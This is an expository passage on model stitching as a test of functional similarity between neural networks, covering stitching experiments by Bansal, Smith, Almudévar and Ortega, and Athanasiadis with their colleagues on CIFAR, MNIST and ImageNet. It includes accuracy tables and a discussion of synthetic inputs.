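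Reducing the source's training data hurt the one-way scores most when the networks were stitched in the middle, which suggested that the outer layers need fewer images. To test this, Bansal and colleagues trained the first three and last three layers on 5,000 images, froze them, and trained the rest on the full dataset. The resulting network's accuracy was within 2% of the original's.

The connector can also raise accuracy, so a gain is evidence of a better source only if the same connector does not give a similar gain with a source only as good as the receiver. The experiment on training-set size included this comparison, since one source was trained on as many images as the receiver.

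### Making the task finer

A stitch can pass because the task requires little information. A source network can discard every difference between cats and dogs and still separate animals from objects. Bansal and colleagues trained a network on this two-way task and stitched it into an ordinary ten-class CIFAR-10 network. The first half of its layers did about as well as ordinary ones, but the later layers did worse. Testing on ten classes showed that the later layers had lost information, which testing on the two-way task could not have shown.

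Almudévar and Ortega prove that similarity on a fine task guarantees similarity on the corresponding coarse task, but not the reverse. Similarity here is strict, meaning that neither representation adds any information about the label once the other is known. Two representations that are similar on the fine task therefore support the same best prediction for every image. If that prediction is 0.5 for maple, 0.3 for oak and 0.2 for rose, both give 0.8 for trees and 0.2 for flowers. The reverse fails because two representations can both give 0.8 for trees but divide it differently between maple and oak.

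They tested this on CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes belong to 20 broader ones. The networks had trained on the fine task, which uses all 100 classes. For the coarse task, the researchers froze the networks and trained a new linear classifier on the 20 broad classes, so both tests used the same representations. For almost every pair of layers, relative accuracy was at least as high on the coarse task as on the fine one. The rare exceptions were pairs with high scores, where small fluctuations in training can reverse the order.

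This regularity is weaker than the theorem, which covers only perfect similarity. Suppose a target representation separates trees (maple and oak) from flowers (rose and tulip) and nothing else, while a source separates maple and rose from oak and tulip. Each network gets 50% on the four classes. If each receiver can also respond to the other network's distinction, stitching gives 50% in both directions, so the two-way score is perfect. On trees versus flowers, however, the target's network gets 100%, while the hybrid that feeds the source's representation into the target's receiver gets 50%.

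Almudévar and Ortega also state the result for restricted connector families, where similarity means that stitching does not raise the loss. Their proof assumes that equal average losses on the fine task imply equal losses on the coarse one, which this example contradicts. On CIFAR-100 the order probably holds because many of a network's mistakes confuse classes within the same broad class. Random guessing also gives 5% accuracy on the coarse task and 1% on the fine one, which raises the coarse scores of poor stitches.

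### Why representational similarity implies functional similarity

Reconstructing the input is the most detailed task possible, and any label that depends only on the image is a coarser version of it. Almudévar and Ortega define representational similarity as the limiting case where the task is reconstruction. Two representations with the same information about the image therefore have the same information about every such label. But they can have the same information about a label and different information about the image, because a classifier can discard whatever its task does not need. For example, two bird classifiers may agree on every species while only one retains information about the background.

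The implication holds when a connector reproduces the target representation exactly, because the receiver then gets its usual input. It can fail when the match is only close, as in the earlier example where a connector explained 99% of the variance but left accuracy at chance. *Towards a Learning Theory of Representation Alignment* (2025) addresses the approximate case for squared-error loss by bounding the error after stitching in terms of kernel alignment, a family of scores that includes CKA.

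### Networks that pass by using different cues

Neither extra requirement helps if different cues in the test data predict the same label. Smith and colleagues built such a dataset, which they call "Correlated", by giving each MNIST digit its own background colour, so that every 0 is on red, every 1 on green, and so on. They trained one ResNet-18 to recognise digits on randomly coloured backgrounds and another to recognise the background colour behind random digits. A third network learned colours from plain patches with no digits.

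The connector was a 1×1 convolution with batch normalisation on both sides. It was trained for ten epochs to predict the labels of the Correlated images and tested on new Correlated images. The table gives average accuracy in per cent over five initialisations, with the cut before the first residual block.

| Network | Alone | Feeding the digit network | Fed by the digit network |
|---|---|---|---|
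| Digit network | 97.8 | 99.5 | 99.6 |
| Colour network | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Colour-patch network | 68.6 | 99.9 | 98.5 |

The digit and colour networks have relative accuracies of 1.02 and 1.00, so they pass the two-way test despite using different cues. The table covers only the earliest cut, where even untrained sources often stitch well. But when the colour network fed the digit network at each of the four later cuts, the stitched accuracy was also higher than the digit network's own.

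Restricting the connector did not solve the problem. With a moderate L1 penalty at the last cut, a colour network still reached 99.9% when stitched into a digit network, but only 89.0% when stitched into itself.

The last row also counts against using asymmetry as a measure of quality. The colour-patch and digit networks each improve the other, so by that measure each would be better than the other. Even self-stitching raises the digit network's accuracy from 97.8% to 99.5%, presumably because the connector learns to use the colours. This objection is weaker against Bansal and colleagues, whose connectors had no such new cue to learn.

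Smith and colleagues then removed all the shared information. A receiver trained on grey digits reached 100% accuracy at every cut when its input was a colour network's activations for plain colour patches. They obtained similar results with ResNet-50s on larger datasets. The table gives accuracy in per cent. "Stylized" ImageNet has repainted textures, which push a network to rely on shape. The noise consists of 1,000 random clusters of activations, one for each ImageNet class.

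| Source and receiver | Cut 1 | Cut 2 | Cut 3 | Cut 4 | Cut 5 | Before classifier | Receiver's baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet into Stylized | 58.4 | 58.6 | 61.5 | 65.3 | 70.4 | 74.3 | 60.2 |
| Stylized into ImageNet | 10.6 | 11.2 | 17.6 | 30.3 | 45.5 | 49.2 | 76.1 |
| ImageNet (10 classes) into birdsong | 15.4 | 19.0 | 25.0 | 46.2 | 75.6 | 88.4 | 78.0 |
| Clustered noise into ImageNet | 4.8 | 4.1 | 96.6 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 76.1 |

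In the birdsong row, the connector learns to turn each of ten kinds of photograph into activations that the receiver classifies as a particular bird. Smith and colleagues attribute the successes to clustering, since the connector only has to move whole groups of activations. They also stitched a digit network to itself with the labels shifted by one, so that the stitched network had to classify a 7 as an 8. This worked too, especially at later cuts.

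In the birdsong and noise experiments, the researchers departed from ordinary practice by fitting and testing the connector on inputs unrelated to the receiver's task. These experiments show what a connector can do more than what researchers would conclude from a careful comparison. The Correlated experiment is the more serious problem, because it follows the usual procedure and real datasets contain similar cues.

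A two-way test would reject the ImageNet and Stylized pair, but perhaps for the wrong reason. The Stylized network gets only 56.2% on its own images, so its 49.2% as a source may mainly reflect how hard those images are.

### Requiring shared invariances

The colour network gives a red 0 and a red 1 nearly the same activations, while the digit network distinguishes them. This difference does not show up on the Correlated images because they contain no red 1s. In *Grounding Functional Similarity*, Athanasiadis and colleagues construct the missing inputs. Their forward–backward requirement is that if the source gives two inputs the same activations at the cut, the receiver's original network must also process them similarly. The hybrid does so automatically, since everything after the cut depends only on those activations.

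"Backward" refers to going from activations back to the inputs that could have produced them. It does not mean swapping the two networks.

To find such inputs, the researchers use a method that Nanda and colleagues published in 2022. For each training image $x$, they start from random noise $x'$ and take 200 gradient steps to reduce

$$\frac{\lVert f_{\le i}(x') - f_{\le i}(x) \rVert_F}{\lVert f_{\le i}(x) \rVert_F}.$$

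The synthetic input has almost the same activations as $x$ in the source, but it may look quite different. They fit the connector only on these synthetic inputs, giving them to both the source and the receiver's original network, and then test the hybrid on ordinary images. The connector family stays the same and the connector's inputs hardly change, but the values it has to reproduce may change a lot.

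Suppose a source neuron outputs 1 for cats and −1 for dogs because it responds to a coloured marker, and a target neuron outputs the same values because it responds to the shape of the ears. On ordinary marked images, a connector that copies the source value matches the target exactly. The synthetic inputs preserve the marker's effect on the source but not the ears, so the target neuron might output only 0.2 and −0.2 on them. Least squares then sets the connector's weight to 0.2, and on real images the receiver gets a fifth of its usual signal. If the source also responded to ears, the synthetic inputs would probably preserve more of them and the weight would stay closer to 1.

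This works only with objectives whose targets come from the receiver's original network (soft-label matching, direct matching and FuLA). Task-loss matching uses the original labels, so it serves as a control. If a connector fitted on synthetic inputs still learns to predict the labels, those inputs still contain class information.

### What the stricter test changes

Athanasiadis and colleagues stitched several ResNet-18s into the same CIFAR-10 receiver. The sources were the receiver's own network, a copy trained from another random seed, a network that had learned its features without labels, and one trained on images with coloured markers that revealed the class. The last network was barely more accurate than chance on unmarked images, so it relied almost entirely on the markers.

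With ordinary fitting, every objective gave high similarity at deep cuts, even for the network that relied on markers. With synthetic inputs, similarity for that network soon fell to chance under all three eligible objectives, and it fell more steeply the more the source's training differed from the receiver's. Task-loss matching still gave high scores on the same inputs, so the drop was not simply due to unusable images.

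The stricter test also greatly reduced the connector's reliance on markers that neither network had seen in training. The reduction was less complete for soft-label matching on transformers.

Ordinary stitching had suggested that robust networks, which are trained to resist adversarial examples, were functionally similar to non-robust ones. Under the stricter test, the two kinds appeared less similar, and pairs of robust networks appeared the most similar. The main patterns recurred with other convolutional networks, with transformers and on larger images.

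The two procedures also differ in how the connector is trained. Ordinary fitting used random flips and crops of the images and fitting on synthetic inputs did not, but removing them from ordinary fitting had little effect. Ordinary fitting also let the batch-normalisation statistics update, while fitting on synthetic inputs kept them frozen. This difference cannot explain the whole drop, because the task-loss control also used frozen statistics and the transformers showed similar trends. The ImageNet-100 results are less certain because the researchers found that the synthetic inputs there matched the originals less well in meaning.

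The synthetic inputs may not be a fair test. They start as noise and are tuned to one network's activations, so they may resemble adversarial examples more than photographs. Two non-robust networks could process every natural image in the same way and still respond differently to these synthetic inputs. A low score is therefore evidence that the networks differ on some inputs, but much weaker evidence that they process photographs differently.

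The requirement is also one-way. A source that gave every input different activations would satisfy it automatically, however much irrelevant detail it kept, because there would be no matching pairs to test. Showing that two networks ignore the same differences requires repeating the procedure with the roles reversed. The procedure takes a lot of computation because every cut needs its own synthetic dataset. Generating each dataset at 200 steps per image takes as many passes over the images as the 200 epochs used to train the source, although each pass runs only through the layers before the cut.
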